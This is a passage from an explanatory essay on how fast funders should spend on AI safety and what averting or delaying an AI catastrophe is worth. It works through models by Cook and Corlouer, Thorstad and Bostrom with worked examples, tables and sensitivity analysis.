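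The same rule works for the three distributions for full automation. I use 4, 10 and 30 years to represent the three periods and count "never" as 30. Under the middle distribution, the donor gives 0.40 × 25% + 0.35 × 10% + 0.25 × 3.3%, or about 14% of the starting sum a year until the end of 2030. The figure is 21% under the short distribution and 7% under the long one.

Dickens used smooth curves with a median of seven years, close to that of the middle distribution, and got about 20% a year at first. That is higher than 14% mainly because the curves include dates less than four years away. Dickens advises recalculating before each donation, since the forecast will have changed.

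The rule leaves out investment returns. Dickens expects about 5% a year after inflation, which would hardly change the result. A commenter thought it reasonable to expect 50% to 100% a year from funds that bet on AI, given their recent record. Dickens replied that a few very good years are, if anything, weak evidence of lower future returns.

### Cook and Corlouer's equations

Giving equal amounts each year is a reasonable compromise, but nothing in the rule shows that it is the best plan. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, looked for the plan that gives the highest chance of a good outcome. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety. The simplified form of their model has three equations:

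**dM/dt = iM − x**

**dR/dt = x^η**

**U = ∫ p(t) × 1/(1 + e^(−l(R(t) − R₀))) dt**

The symbols have these meanings:

- M is the money left, i is the yearly return on it, and x is the amount the funder spends per year. (Cook and Corlouer write r for the return, which here would clash with the returns to research effort.)
- R is the stock of safety research, and η says how quickly the returns to spending diminish within a year.
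- p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t.
- R₀ is the amount of research that gives a 50% chance of success, and l is the steepness of the curve around that point.
- U is the overall chance of success, averaged over the possible dates.

The third equation has the same structure as the master formula, with an integral in place of the sum. The fraction inside the integral is an S-shaped curve that is steepest at R₀.

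Cook and Corlouer set η at 0.3, so doubling a year's spending raises the pace of research by only 23%. Spending $100 million in each of two years therefore buys 62% more research than spending $200 million in one. This is a strong reason to spread spending out, even if savings earn nothing.

The full model adds influence, meaning control over how companies develop AI, gained through personal contacts or policy. Research loses 3% of its value a year and influence loses about a quarter, while competition makes new influence more expensive. The model also applies a discount of 2% a year to account for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. It combines research and influence into preparedness, S, using the same kind of formula that earlier combined computing power and labour.

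The technical description misprints the chance of success in the full model as 1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)), which can't be a probability because it is always above 1. The correct function is 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

### The trade-off by hand

Solving the equations takes software, but two periods are enough to see how they work. Suppose a funder has $100 million and the explosion comes in either 2030 or 2040. Whatever the funder doesn't spend before 2030 doubles in value, and the funder spends it before 2040 if the explosion hasn't happened yet. To keep the arithmetic easy, let η be 0.5, so that each period's research is the square root of its spending in millions. Let l be 0.3 and R₀ be 10. If the funder spends half the money in the first period:

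1. Research in 2030 is √50, or 7.1.
2. The other $50 million grows to $100 million and adds √100, or 10, so research in 2040 is 17.1.
3. The chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−0.3 × (7.1 − 10))), or 29%, in 2030. The same formula gives 89% in 2040.
4. If the two dates are equally likely, the overall chance is 59%.

The table repeats this for other plans. In the last column, R₀ is 20 instead of 10, which makes the problem hard.

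| Spent before 2030 | Ordinary problem, 50% chance of 2030 | Ordinary problem, 10% chance of 2030 | Hard problem, 50% chance of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.2% | 70.3% | 7.5% |
| $25 million | 54.0% | 82.6% | 15.8% |
| $50 million | 59.3% | 83.3% | 15.7% |
| $75 million | 62.4% | 80.3% | 12.5% |
| $100 million | 50.0% | 50.0% | 4.7% |

For the ordinary problem, the best plan is to spend about $80 million early if the dates are equally likely, and about $43 million if 2030 has only a 10% chance. Even at 10%, spending nothing early is a poor plan, because the first few million dollars buy a lot of research.

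For the hard problem, the best early amount is only about $37 million, even though 2030 and 2040 are equally likely. Spending everything before 2030 would still leave a 95% chance of failure in 2030, whereas a funder who saves most of the money has about a 31% chance of success in 2040. Saving that much makes sense only if the later date is likely enough. If 2030 had a 90% chance, the best early amount would rise to about $82 million.

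### The best spending rates

Cook and Corlouer ran the full model for three median dates of AGI and three levels of difficulty. They defined difficulty mainly by the chance of success if AGI arrived at once: 25% for an easy problem, 10% for a medium one and 4% for a hard one. The spending rates in the table are approximate yearly averages for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital. The gains are for the best plan relative to spending 4% a year indefinitely, split equally between research and influence.

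| | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: best spending rate | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Easy: gain | 38% | 18% | 12% |
| Medium: best spending rate | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Medium: gain | 39% | 15% | 12% |
| Hard: best spending rate | 35% | 8% | 5% |
| Hard: gain | 12% | 6% | 2% |

(For hard problems with later medians, Cook and Corlouer quote rates between 5% and 9% in different places. Their text also puts the gain for the medium problem and 2040 at around 30%, but their table has 14.9%.)

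The gains are relative, so a gain of 39% would raise a 20% chance of success to about 28%. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year on AI risk, and concluded that this was too little. A funder who spends exactly what its investments earn would gain less from switching to the best plan, usually only 5% to 15%.

With a median date of 2030, the funder spends faster on the hard problem than on easier ones, presumably because savings have no time to grow. If the median is 2050, the hard problem gets the slowest spending. At a 4% chance of success, the S-shaped curve is nearly flat, and an extra unit of preparedness does less than a sixth of the good it would do at 50%. A patient funder can let the money grow until it is enough to reach the steep part of the curve.

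A problem that looks hopeless doesn't always justify saving. Cook and Corlouer found that saving despite an early median was worthwhile only occasionally. The steep part had to be within reach in the next few decades, the discount rate had to be low, and influence had to be either unimportant or not much more expensive later. If no affordable amount of work reaches the steep part, a steadier rate of spending is better. Conversely, a funder should spend fast despite a late median if influence is essential and quickly becoming more expensive.

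The amount of starting capital mattered more than the spending schedule. Ten times as much capital roughly doubled the discounted chance of success, from 0.32 to 0.67. It also raised the best spending rate, since a rich funder can reach the steep part of the curve immediately.

### What a warning is worth

In the main results, the funder never learns the date in advance. Cook and Corlouer also tried a version with a "fire alarm", after which the funder knows when AGI will arrive and can spend part of the remaining money. Spending 10% of the remainder over six months raised the value of the best plan by 36%, and spending 20% over a year raised it by 56%.

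A warning is useful because it lets the funder use some of the savings even if the date is early. In the two-period example, suppose a warning allows the funder to spend a fifth of the savings just before 2030. For the ordinary problem with equally likely dates, the best amount to spend early falls from $80 million to about $65 million, and the chance of success rises from 62.5% to 71.3%, a relative gain of 14%.

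In Cook and Corlouer's model, however, a warning made it better to spend more beforehand, which they had not expected. This is probably because they assumed that last-minute money buys very little research. With their exponent of 0.05, spending ten times as much speeds up research by only 12%. Earlier work helps more in the model, because doubling the stock of research before the warning raises last-minute output by 23%.

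A six-month warning may also be too short for today's funders. *We need unhobbled donors*, an essay that urges individual donors to give early, reports that good projects often wait three to six months for a funding decision, so a funder who wants to use a warning would need to approve projects in advance. Even an ideal observer would need much of the available time to detect acceleration, so the 36% and 56% are better read as the value of a reliable warning than as gains a funder can expect.

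### Guesses behind the model

The model has about 40 inputs, and most are guesses. Cook reports spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more", and so in a later addition drew nearly all of them at random from wide ranges. The best constant spending rate was then only 4% to 6% a year, and the best plan with one change of rate spent about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These runs used few samples, but they support a much smaller increase in spending than the 30% for a medium problem with a median of 2030.

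A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought the discount rate of 2% a year was far too high for risks other than AI. A lower rate would favour more saving.

Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is its treatment of other people's research, especially if AGI arrives late. Academics and companies may do much of the work without the funder's money, and if they do most of it, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that spending can't change the date of AGI and that returns to spending diminish at the same rate every year. Their software doesn't always find the best plan, so the gains in the table may be too low.

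### What has changed since 2022

The most obvious change since Cook and Corlouer's report is in the money available. They counted $32.3 billion of wealth in the effective altruism movement and assumed that about $4 billion of it was for AI safety. More than half of the $32.3 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt the month after the report appeared. Their starting assumption of smooth 20% annual growth poorly described such concentrated wealth.

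Much more money may be coming. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes new funding of $40 billion a year that depends on two share listings. Anthropic has since gone public, but *We need unhobbled donors* points out that employees must wait months after a listing before they can sell their shares. Cook and Corlouer doubted that new donors would change their results much. But $40 billion a year is ten times their entire starting budget, so an extra dollar is worth more before the new funding arrives.

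Some large funders already act on this reasoning in other fields. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) explains that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and the foundation Good Ventures are speeding up their giving to global health because they expect more donors in the coming years and want to create projects that those donors can expand. AI safety is short of organisations as well as money, and Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is looking for founders to start new organisations.

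Forecasts have also moved since October 2022, when the median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2040, about 18 years away. The median for full automation in the middle distribution is about seven years away. Of Cook and Corlouer's cases, the one with a median of 2030 is the closest match. Their model would need new inputs before anyone could apply its 30% figure to 2027, but Dickens's much simpler rule also favours fast spending, at 14% to 20% a year.

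The strongest new argument for saving is that AI could do much of the research. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode from 2026, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that funders should not treat AGI as a deadline for spending. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times, and that most philanthropic money should be spent during the explosion, when AI systems could replace scarce human staff. If AI can replace those staff, last-minute money would buy far more research than Cook and Corlouer assumed.

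Cook later noted that the warning period in their model can represent a time of automated research with higher returns to safety spending. But Cook guesses that capital will most likely not be useful after superintelligence, which favours faster giving. MacAskill similarly worries that philanthropy may only grow well through step-by-step experience in the real world, which no amount of AI labour could speed up.

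*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a 2026 reply from the funding platform Manifund, reports that a draft by MacAskill suggests large donors give about 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. The reply recommends 30% to 50%, mainly because other donors' money is also invested in AI, so it will grow as well. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all the funding. If the donor waits until that $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that other donors expect to give will have grown to $1 trillion, and the donor's share will be about 1%.

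With logarithmic returns, a donor's impact depends on their share of total spending, so growth that all donors enjoy gives none of them a reason to wait. Cheaper AI labour doesn't change this, since it makes everyone's money buy more. Saving is better only for a donor whose investments outgrow everyone else's, or who can't find good projects now. The second reason can apply to someone with billions to give but hardly applies to small donors, and MacAskill and Davidson accept that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

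Savings in AI shares could also lose most of their value in a crash. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted cited an estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. At 10%, the expected loss is only 8% of the savings. But a crash would probably accompany slower AI progress, so the savings would shrink in the cases where the explosion comes late and the funder needs them. Funders who save for late dates should therefore keep some of the money outside AI.

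MacAskill also agrees that the best spending now may be the kind that helps funders give more effectively during the explosion. Both sides would pay for this work, which includes starting organisations and learning which grants work. They still disagree about how much more to spend. Dickens's rule implies spending about 43% of the starting sum by the end of 2029 under the middle distribution, which is well within the reply's range, and about 21% even under the long distribution. To justify spending as little as 5%, a funder would need to be confident that money will still buy useful safety work after AI has taken over the research.

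## Deciding what averting or delaying a catastrophe is worth

In the running example, V was always eight billion lives, the number of people alive now. Someone who also counts future generations has to estimate how long humanity would last after surviving an intelligence explosion. If later centuries are just as dangerous, averting one catastrophe only delays extinction until another one happens.

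### When the risk never falls

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that a high risk of extinction doesn't make reducing it more valuable. His basic model, which comes from Ord, has one value v for every century that humanity survives and one chance of extinction q in every century. (Thorstad writes r for the risk, which here would clash with the returns to research effort.) Suppose some safety work removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries:

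1. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v + v(1−q) + v(1−q)² + …, which adds up to v/q.
2. The work raises the chance of surviving this century by f × q.
3. The work is therefore worth f × q × v/q, or **f × v**.

If the risk of catastrophe is the same every century, the value of halving it for this century doesn't depend on how high it is. At 20% a century, halving it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a future that lasts five centuries on average, a gain of half a century. At 2%, halving it adds only one point, but the future lasts 50 centuries on average, so the gain is the same. Removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century.

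Work that lowers the risk by a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. Removing 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century if the risk is 0.2%, but only 1/200 of a century if the risk is 20%.

More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. Thorstad lets the value of a century grow in proportion to the number of centuries survived, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first. At a risk of 20% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth half a century. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries survived, the same work is worth 4.5 centuries. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, with no growth in value, is worth five ninths of a century.

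For the ten researchers, the leverage for 2030 was 16,000 lives. If each century counts as eight billion lives and the risk stays at 20%, V is 40 billion lives and the leverage rises to 80,000, so counting all future generations makes the work only five times as valuable.

### The time of perils

The result changes if the present is unusually dangerous. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has the technology to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. If humanity survives this period, the risk falls sharply and the future may be very long.

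Suppose the dangerous period ends with this century and the risk is L in every later century. Surviving this century is then worth v/L instead of v/q, and the work is worth **f × v × q/L**, so a higher risk now again makes the work more valuable. The table shows the value, in centuries, of removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk. The first column follows from this formula, and the others are Thorstad's results for longer periods of danger.

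| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for a two-century period and a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and table give 16.)

The danger therefore has to end soon and the later risk has to be very low. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect this and finds none of them convincing:

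- **Wisdom.** Ord hopes that humanity will become more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad replies that this account lacks detail and that the effects would be too small. India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so uniting the world would multiply what their governments have at stake by less than seven. Even for a country with 5%, the factor would be only 20. A fall in risk from 20% to 0.1% is 200-fold.
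- **Wealth.** In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend more on safety and eventually drive the risk towards zero. But the model blames the risk on consumption, whereas the people most worried about extinction blame new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids could steer one towards Earth. And countries may leave the spending to each other.
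- **Space.** Settling other planets protects against asteroids and volcanoes. Ord, however, puts all natural risks at 1 in 10,000 over the next century and the total at 1 in 6. A hostile superintelligence or an engineered disease could probably reach Mars too.

A fourth reason risk might fall is a well-managed intelligence explosion, which could reduce it further and faster than the other three. Bostrom (2026) suggests in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that superintelligent AI with the right goals could help prevent wars, counter new bioweapons and warn people about the consequences of major decisions. Thorstad mentions the idea in a footnote but doesn't respond to it, because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper.

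His general objection still applies. If the present is dangerous because of new technology, faster progress could make the future more dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists highly destructive technologies and new ways of concentrating power among the challenges an explosion would bring, and some of these would arise before anyone had a trustworthy superintelligence to consult. In the version Thorstad mentions, safety comes from putting civilisation under a single entity's control, which many people would consider itself a catastrophe.

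Thorstad also disputes that an explosion is likely, but that matters less here because the master formula uses V only for cases in which an explosion starts. The relevant probability is therefore the chance that risk falls after an explosion that goes well.

Nobody has good evidence about that probability, but even a low one makes the future worth much more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% after this century, and that it otherwise stays at 20%. The future after surviving this century is then worth 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 5, or 104.5 centuries, about 21 times as much as with constant risk. With a 1% chance, it is still worth three times as much. The ten researchers' leverage would be about 1.7 million lives in the first case and 240,000 in the second.

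Thorstad's result is a good reason not to assume an enormous V, but a planner who accepts expected values can stay near his figure of one century only by being very confident that the risk won't fall. However, the larger V comes almost entirely from a possibility that nobody can check. People who distrust such calculations can rely instead on the value of the eight billion lives at stake now, which doesn't depend on that possibility.

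### Bostrom's model for people alive now

Counting only people alive now can favour building superintelligence sooner, even at some risk to their lives, because most of them will die within decades if nothing changes. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

He assumes people have 40 years left to live on average. With superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a remaining life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, launching at once raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

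Waiting can be better still, because safety research continues in the meantime. Let P be the risk of launching today, k the rate at which research lowers it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to wait is:

**t = (1/k) × ln[P(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)]**

If the logarithm is negative, launching at once is best. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level every year, so k is 0.105. With m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, the expression in square brackets is 1.074 and the best wait is eight months.

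The wait is short because the gains and losses from waiting nearly cancel from the first year. During that year, the risk falls from 20% to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die, and four fifths of them would have survived a launch at the start, a loss of about two points.

Very fast and very slow safety progress both shorten the wait. If the initial risk is 95%, the best wait is 17 years when the risk falls by 0.1% a year, 31 years at 1%, 15 years at 10% and five years at 50%. Slow progress makes waiting nearly useless, and fast progress soon finishes the job. (Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years instead of 31, a misprint that a commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found.)

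In a more detailed version, safety research goes fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. In one case, the risk is 20% today and falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives in five years. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, and 5% after that. The best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months. A planner who could also choose when AGI arrives would follow what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", skipping the five years and pausing for about 16 months.

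In another version, Bostrom adds safety tests, so the decision to launch depends on their results as well as on time. In the five-year case, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. He says none of this supports a particular policy by itself, because real pauses can go wrong in many ways.

### Which assumptions produce the short wait

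The best wait depends heavily on Bostrom's assumption that 2.5% of people die every year, starting now, which he uses to get an average of 40 remaining years. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. The actual rate is lower because most people alive are young enough that their deaths are decades away. With 0.75% in the formula, the best wait in the example rises from eight months to 11 years. In practice the wait would be slightly shorter, because people alive now will die at a higher rate as they age.

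The best launch date also depends on how much someone discounts the future. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, launching at once is optimal in the basic model. For someone who values each future year 3% less than the one before, waiting 29 years is optimal, because distant centuries of extra life no longer count for much.

The largest difference comes from whose survival is counted. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) considers the survival of humanity as a whole. Deaths from old age don't shorten humanity's future, so the downside of waiting is the risk that something else causes extinction first. Bostrom summarises Binder's rule as waiting to launch until the proportional yearly gain in safety has fallen to that yearly risk. The table applies both approaches to a launch risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year.

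| What counts | Yearly risk while waiting | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years of people alive now, Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% die | 8 months | 19% |
| Life-years of people alive now, current death rate | 0.75% die | 11 years | 6% |
| Humanity's survival | 1% chance of extinction | 8 years | 9% |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% chance of extinction | 29 years | 0.9% |
| Humanity's survival | 0.01% chance of extinction | 51 years | 0.1% |

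Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In this example, other extinction risks of 0.3% a year would justify a launch risk of just under 3%. The last three rows also make the time-of-perils assumption again, that a successful launch removes the other risks. If it didn't, those risks would be no reason to hurry, because they would be the same with or without superintelligence.

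Even people who care mainly about themselves might wait much longer than eight months. The commenter who found the misprint calculated that if they gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, the best wait would rise to 11 years. They would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk of extinction would fall from 19% to 6%. A small sacrifice reduces the risk this much because life expectancy in the model changes little with the launch date. Waiting the full eight months instead of launching at once adds less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years.

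### What the critics answered

The mathematician Olle Häggström's strongest objection is that Bostrom's model leaves out future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, he also argues that the model counts how long and how well people live but ignores most of what they want. He thinks most people would refuse a large risk of human extinction even for a chance to live to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and he points out that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

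A commenter on the forum version argued that the same reasoning could have told earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality, in which case people alive today might never have existed. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, without endorsing it as the whole truth, and that governments care more about their present citizens than about people who might live in the distant future. The first part of the reply is fair, but it means that the eight-month figure is not advice for humanity.

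Another commenter pointed to a footnote where Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the share of people who die. The simplest model therefore makes no distinction between a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people. Anyone who cares about humanity's survival should think the chance of everyone dying is worse, since 3% of people could rebuild. Bostrom answered that 97% is only the limit below which life expectancy rises, and that a risk below it is not necessarily acceptable.

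Critics also asked why superintelligence should be the only route to longer lives. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or in preserving bodies at very low temperatures would justify a longer wait. His paper tests the effect of a sharp fall in death rates before launch, but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

### When a delay is worth having

Postponing a catastrophe without making it less likely has some value. If everyone dies a year later than they otherwise would, eight billion people gain a year each. That is a fortieth of what they would gain if the catastrophe never happened and they lived 40 more years. But delaying the intelligence explosion also postpones its benefits if it goes well, so most of the value of a delay has to come from making the catastrophe less likely.

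Whether delaying AI development reduces the risk depends on what happens in the meantime. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes progress in safety, the ability to measure risk, and the ability to hold AI development back. Holding it back achieves little if researchers don't use the time to improve safety or can't tell whether the risk has fallen.

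In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new leading model before using it for their own AI research. Anthropic will begin with a 14-day wait.

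A mandatory waiting period would set a minimum length for one part of each round of improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds this rule to the AI Futures Project's model and estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The estimated delays are small because researchers can carry on with the previous model during the wait, and that model is only slightly worse.

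The value of those 126 days depends on when they come. Suppose the risk is 20% and safety research lowers it by 10% a year. The delay then removes 0.7 percentage points of risk, which is equivalent to saving 57 million of the eight billion lives. If the delay comes when research is lowering the risk by 70% a year, Bostrom's fastest rate, it removes 6.8 points, equivalent to about 540 million lives. But people would also die while waiting for better medicine. About 21 million people die of all causes in 126 days, and the delay would be responsible for all of those deaths only if superintelligence could end all deaths immediately. If safety research made no progress during the wait, the delay would have almost no benefit to offset the lives lost.

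Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's commitment not to use the new model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". This wording allows safety researchers to use the model during the 14-day wait, when it could help them most. Häggström still finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had already compared Amodei's approach to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who only slows down when he should stop.

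Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the danger very small would take many years. The formula shows how far apart these views are. To cut a 20% risk to 1% in two years, safety research would have to remove 78% of the remaining risk each year. If it removed 10% each year, the same cut would take 28 years. Nobody has measured this rate, though it affects the value of a delay more than the exact length of the waiting period does.

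Ord has made a case for a moratorium. It could produce a much longer delay than a waiting period if it also stopped companies from continuing with their previous models. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and raced ahead, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

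This disagreement is partly about rivals. Suppose a pause lowers the leading company's risk from 20% to 15%, but a less careful rival with a risk of 40% might overtake it. If the chance of being overtaken is 10%, the overall risk is 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 40%, or 17.5%, so the pause helps. If the chance is 25%, the overall risk is 21.25%, so the pause does harm. The pause makes no difference to the overall risk if the chance of being overtaken is 20%. An agreement that also binds the rivals removes this problem if they keep to it.

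Bostrom lists other ways a pause can fail. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a sudden leap once it ends. A pause that comes too early may discredit a later one, and an exemption for national security may move the work into military programmes. He prefers that a leading company use up its lead on extra safety work, since this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts present leads at only a few months, so this can't provide the years Lifland wants.

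A pause might also never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the forum user wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, which a pause would probably end for a long time. If only people alive now count, a delay of several decades would lose most of the medical benefits. If future generations count too, a long delay does much less harm as long as other extinction risks are low, because a successful intelligence explosion in 2080 could still lead to a safe future. A permanent ban would give up that possibility and leave humanity to reduce the other risks without superintelligence.

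## Checking how far the answer can be trusted

### The full estimate

Every input to the master formula now has a value, so a planner can complete the estimate for the ten researchers who spend 2027 on AI safety. With the middle distribution, the three periods contribute the 2,400, 1,140 and (at most) 80 lives calculated earlier, or 3,620 in total. The short distribution gives about 5,580 and the long one 1,720.

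The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values. All the numbers are illustrations. When q or s changes for 2030, the values for later dates change in proportion.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Lives saved, low to high | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date distribution | Long | Middle | Short | 1,720 to 5,580 | 3 |
| Chance that automation leads to an explosion | 15% | 42% | 80% | 1,290 to 6,900 | 5 |
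| Chance of catastrophe, q | 5% | 20% | 50% | 905 to 9,050 | 10 |
| Lives at stake, V | 4 billion | 8 billion | 836 billion | 1,810 to 378,000 | 209 |
| Share of the risk removed, s | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 72 to 362,000 | 5,000 |

Most of these ranges come from earlier calculations, but the range for q is invented. The 15% applies if research depends on full-size experiments. The high V includes a 10% chance that humanity's future is very long, and the low V assumes that half the people alive would survive. The low s assumes a 99% chance that AI systems later do a hundred times as much work on the same problem. The high s is roughly what Cotton-Barratt's difficulty formula gives if only 1,000 researcher-years of work are ever done.

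Changing all the inputs together gives a far wider spread:

| Date distribution | Other inputs low | Other inputs middle | Other inputs high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 lives | 5,580 lives | 277 million lives |
| Middle | 3 lives | 3,620 lives | 180 million lives |
| Long | 1.5 lives | 1,720 lives | 86 million lives |

The extremes are unlikely, because all five inputs would have to be low or high at once. If the inputs are independent and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the 90% range for the result spans a factor of about 37,000. This comes from squaring the width of each range in powers of ten, adding the squares and taking the square root. About two thirds of the sum of squares comes from s, a quarter from V, and just over 1% from the date distribution.

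The middle estimate also differs from the expected value, because the three values of s are so skewed. If they are equally likely, their average is about 1 in 3,000, and the estimate rises from 3,620 to 122,000 lives. About 99% of that higher figure comes from the most optimistic value of s, so it depends mostly on a guess about how much good the work could do at best.

### Comparing two kinds of work

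How much this spread matters depends on what else the money could fund. Suppose the ten researchers cost $3 million. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation saves a young child's life for about $4,500, so the same money would save about 670 lives through bed nets. With the other inputs at their middle values, the safety work does better if s is above about 1 in 540,000. That threshold is well inside the range for s, so the formula isn't enough to choose between AI safety and bed nets.

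Many of the unknowns cancel when both options are AI safety work. If the ten people train students instead, the leverage is 1,600 lives for 2030, about 2,400 for the 2030s and 8,000 after 2040.

| Date distribution | Research | Teaching | Research divided by teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5,580 lives | 880 lives | 6.3 |
| Middle | 3,620 lives | 1,400 lives | 2.6 |
| Long | 1,720 lives | 1,920 lives | 0.9 |

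A change in V, q, or the chance that automation leads to an explosion cancels out if the factor is the same for every date. An error in s also cancels out if it affects both options equally, for example because the whole problem is harder than people think.

The remaining uncertainty in the ratio comes from the date distribution, which changes it by a factor of seven, and from any error in how the two options compare. If that comparison could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the ratio lies between 0.3 and 19. This range is still too wide to settle every choice, but it spans a factor of about 64 instead of 180 million. The dates hardly mattered for the absolute value, but they affect the ratio about as much as s does.

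Some ratios are more uncertain than this one, since Cotton-Barratt's inputs alone allowed a range of more than a thousand. An unknown also doesn't cancel out if it affects one option more than the other. For instance, later AI labour might replace research but not a former student's political contacts.

### Pulling a weak estimate towards a prior

GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that donors shouldn't act on a number like 3,620 without adjusting it. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, because three reviews are weak evidence and most restaurants are not that good. A prior is what people would expect before seeing the estimate. The weaker the evidence, the closer the final answer should be to the prior.

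If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow bell curves, the rule is simple:

**adjusted value = prior + w × (estimate − prior), where w = (prior spread)² / [(prior spread)² + (error)²]**

Both spreads are standard deviations. Suppose projects that cost $3 million typically save 500 lives, with a spread of 500. The estimate for the ten researchers is 3,600 lives, with an error of 3,600:

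1. w = 500² / (500² + 3,600²) = 0.019.
2. The adjusted value is 500 + 0.019 × 3,100, or about 560 lives.

The estimate has almost no effect, and bed nets now look better. But if the prior has a spread of 5,000 lives, w is 0.66 and the adjusted value is about 2,500 lives, well above the figure for bed nets. The answer therefore depends on how much projects really differ, which is hard to know. David Barry, a commenter on the essay, considers an estimate of $100 per life saved that comes from the top 5% of charities. If cost-effectiveness varies by a factor of 10,000 across the middle 95% of charities, a typical charity saves a life for $4,500. If it varies by only a factor of 10, the figure is $260.

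Karnofsky also rejects the common habit of multiplying a doubtful estimate by 10% or 1% to be safe. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of X with a standard error of X is adjusted to X/(X² + 1). An estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1 and an estimate of 100 becomes about 0.01, so a fixed discount leaves extravagant estimates too high.

In the comments, Ord agreed that weak estimates should move towards a prior, but objected that bell curves (even on a logarithmic scale) are the wrong shape for such extreme cases. This is the weak point in Karnofsky's formula. A bell curve gives almost no probability to actions a hundred times better than usual, so with that prior almost no argument could make a claim of that size credible. Ord also pointed out that the essay's criticisms apply to badly calculated expected values and are no reason to stop maximising properly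 calculated ones.

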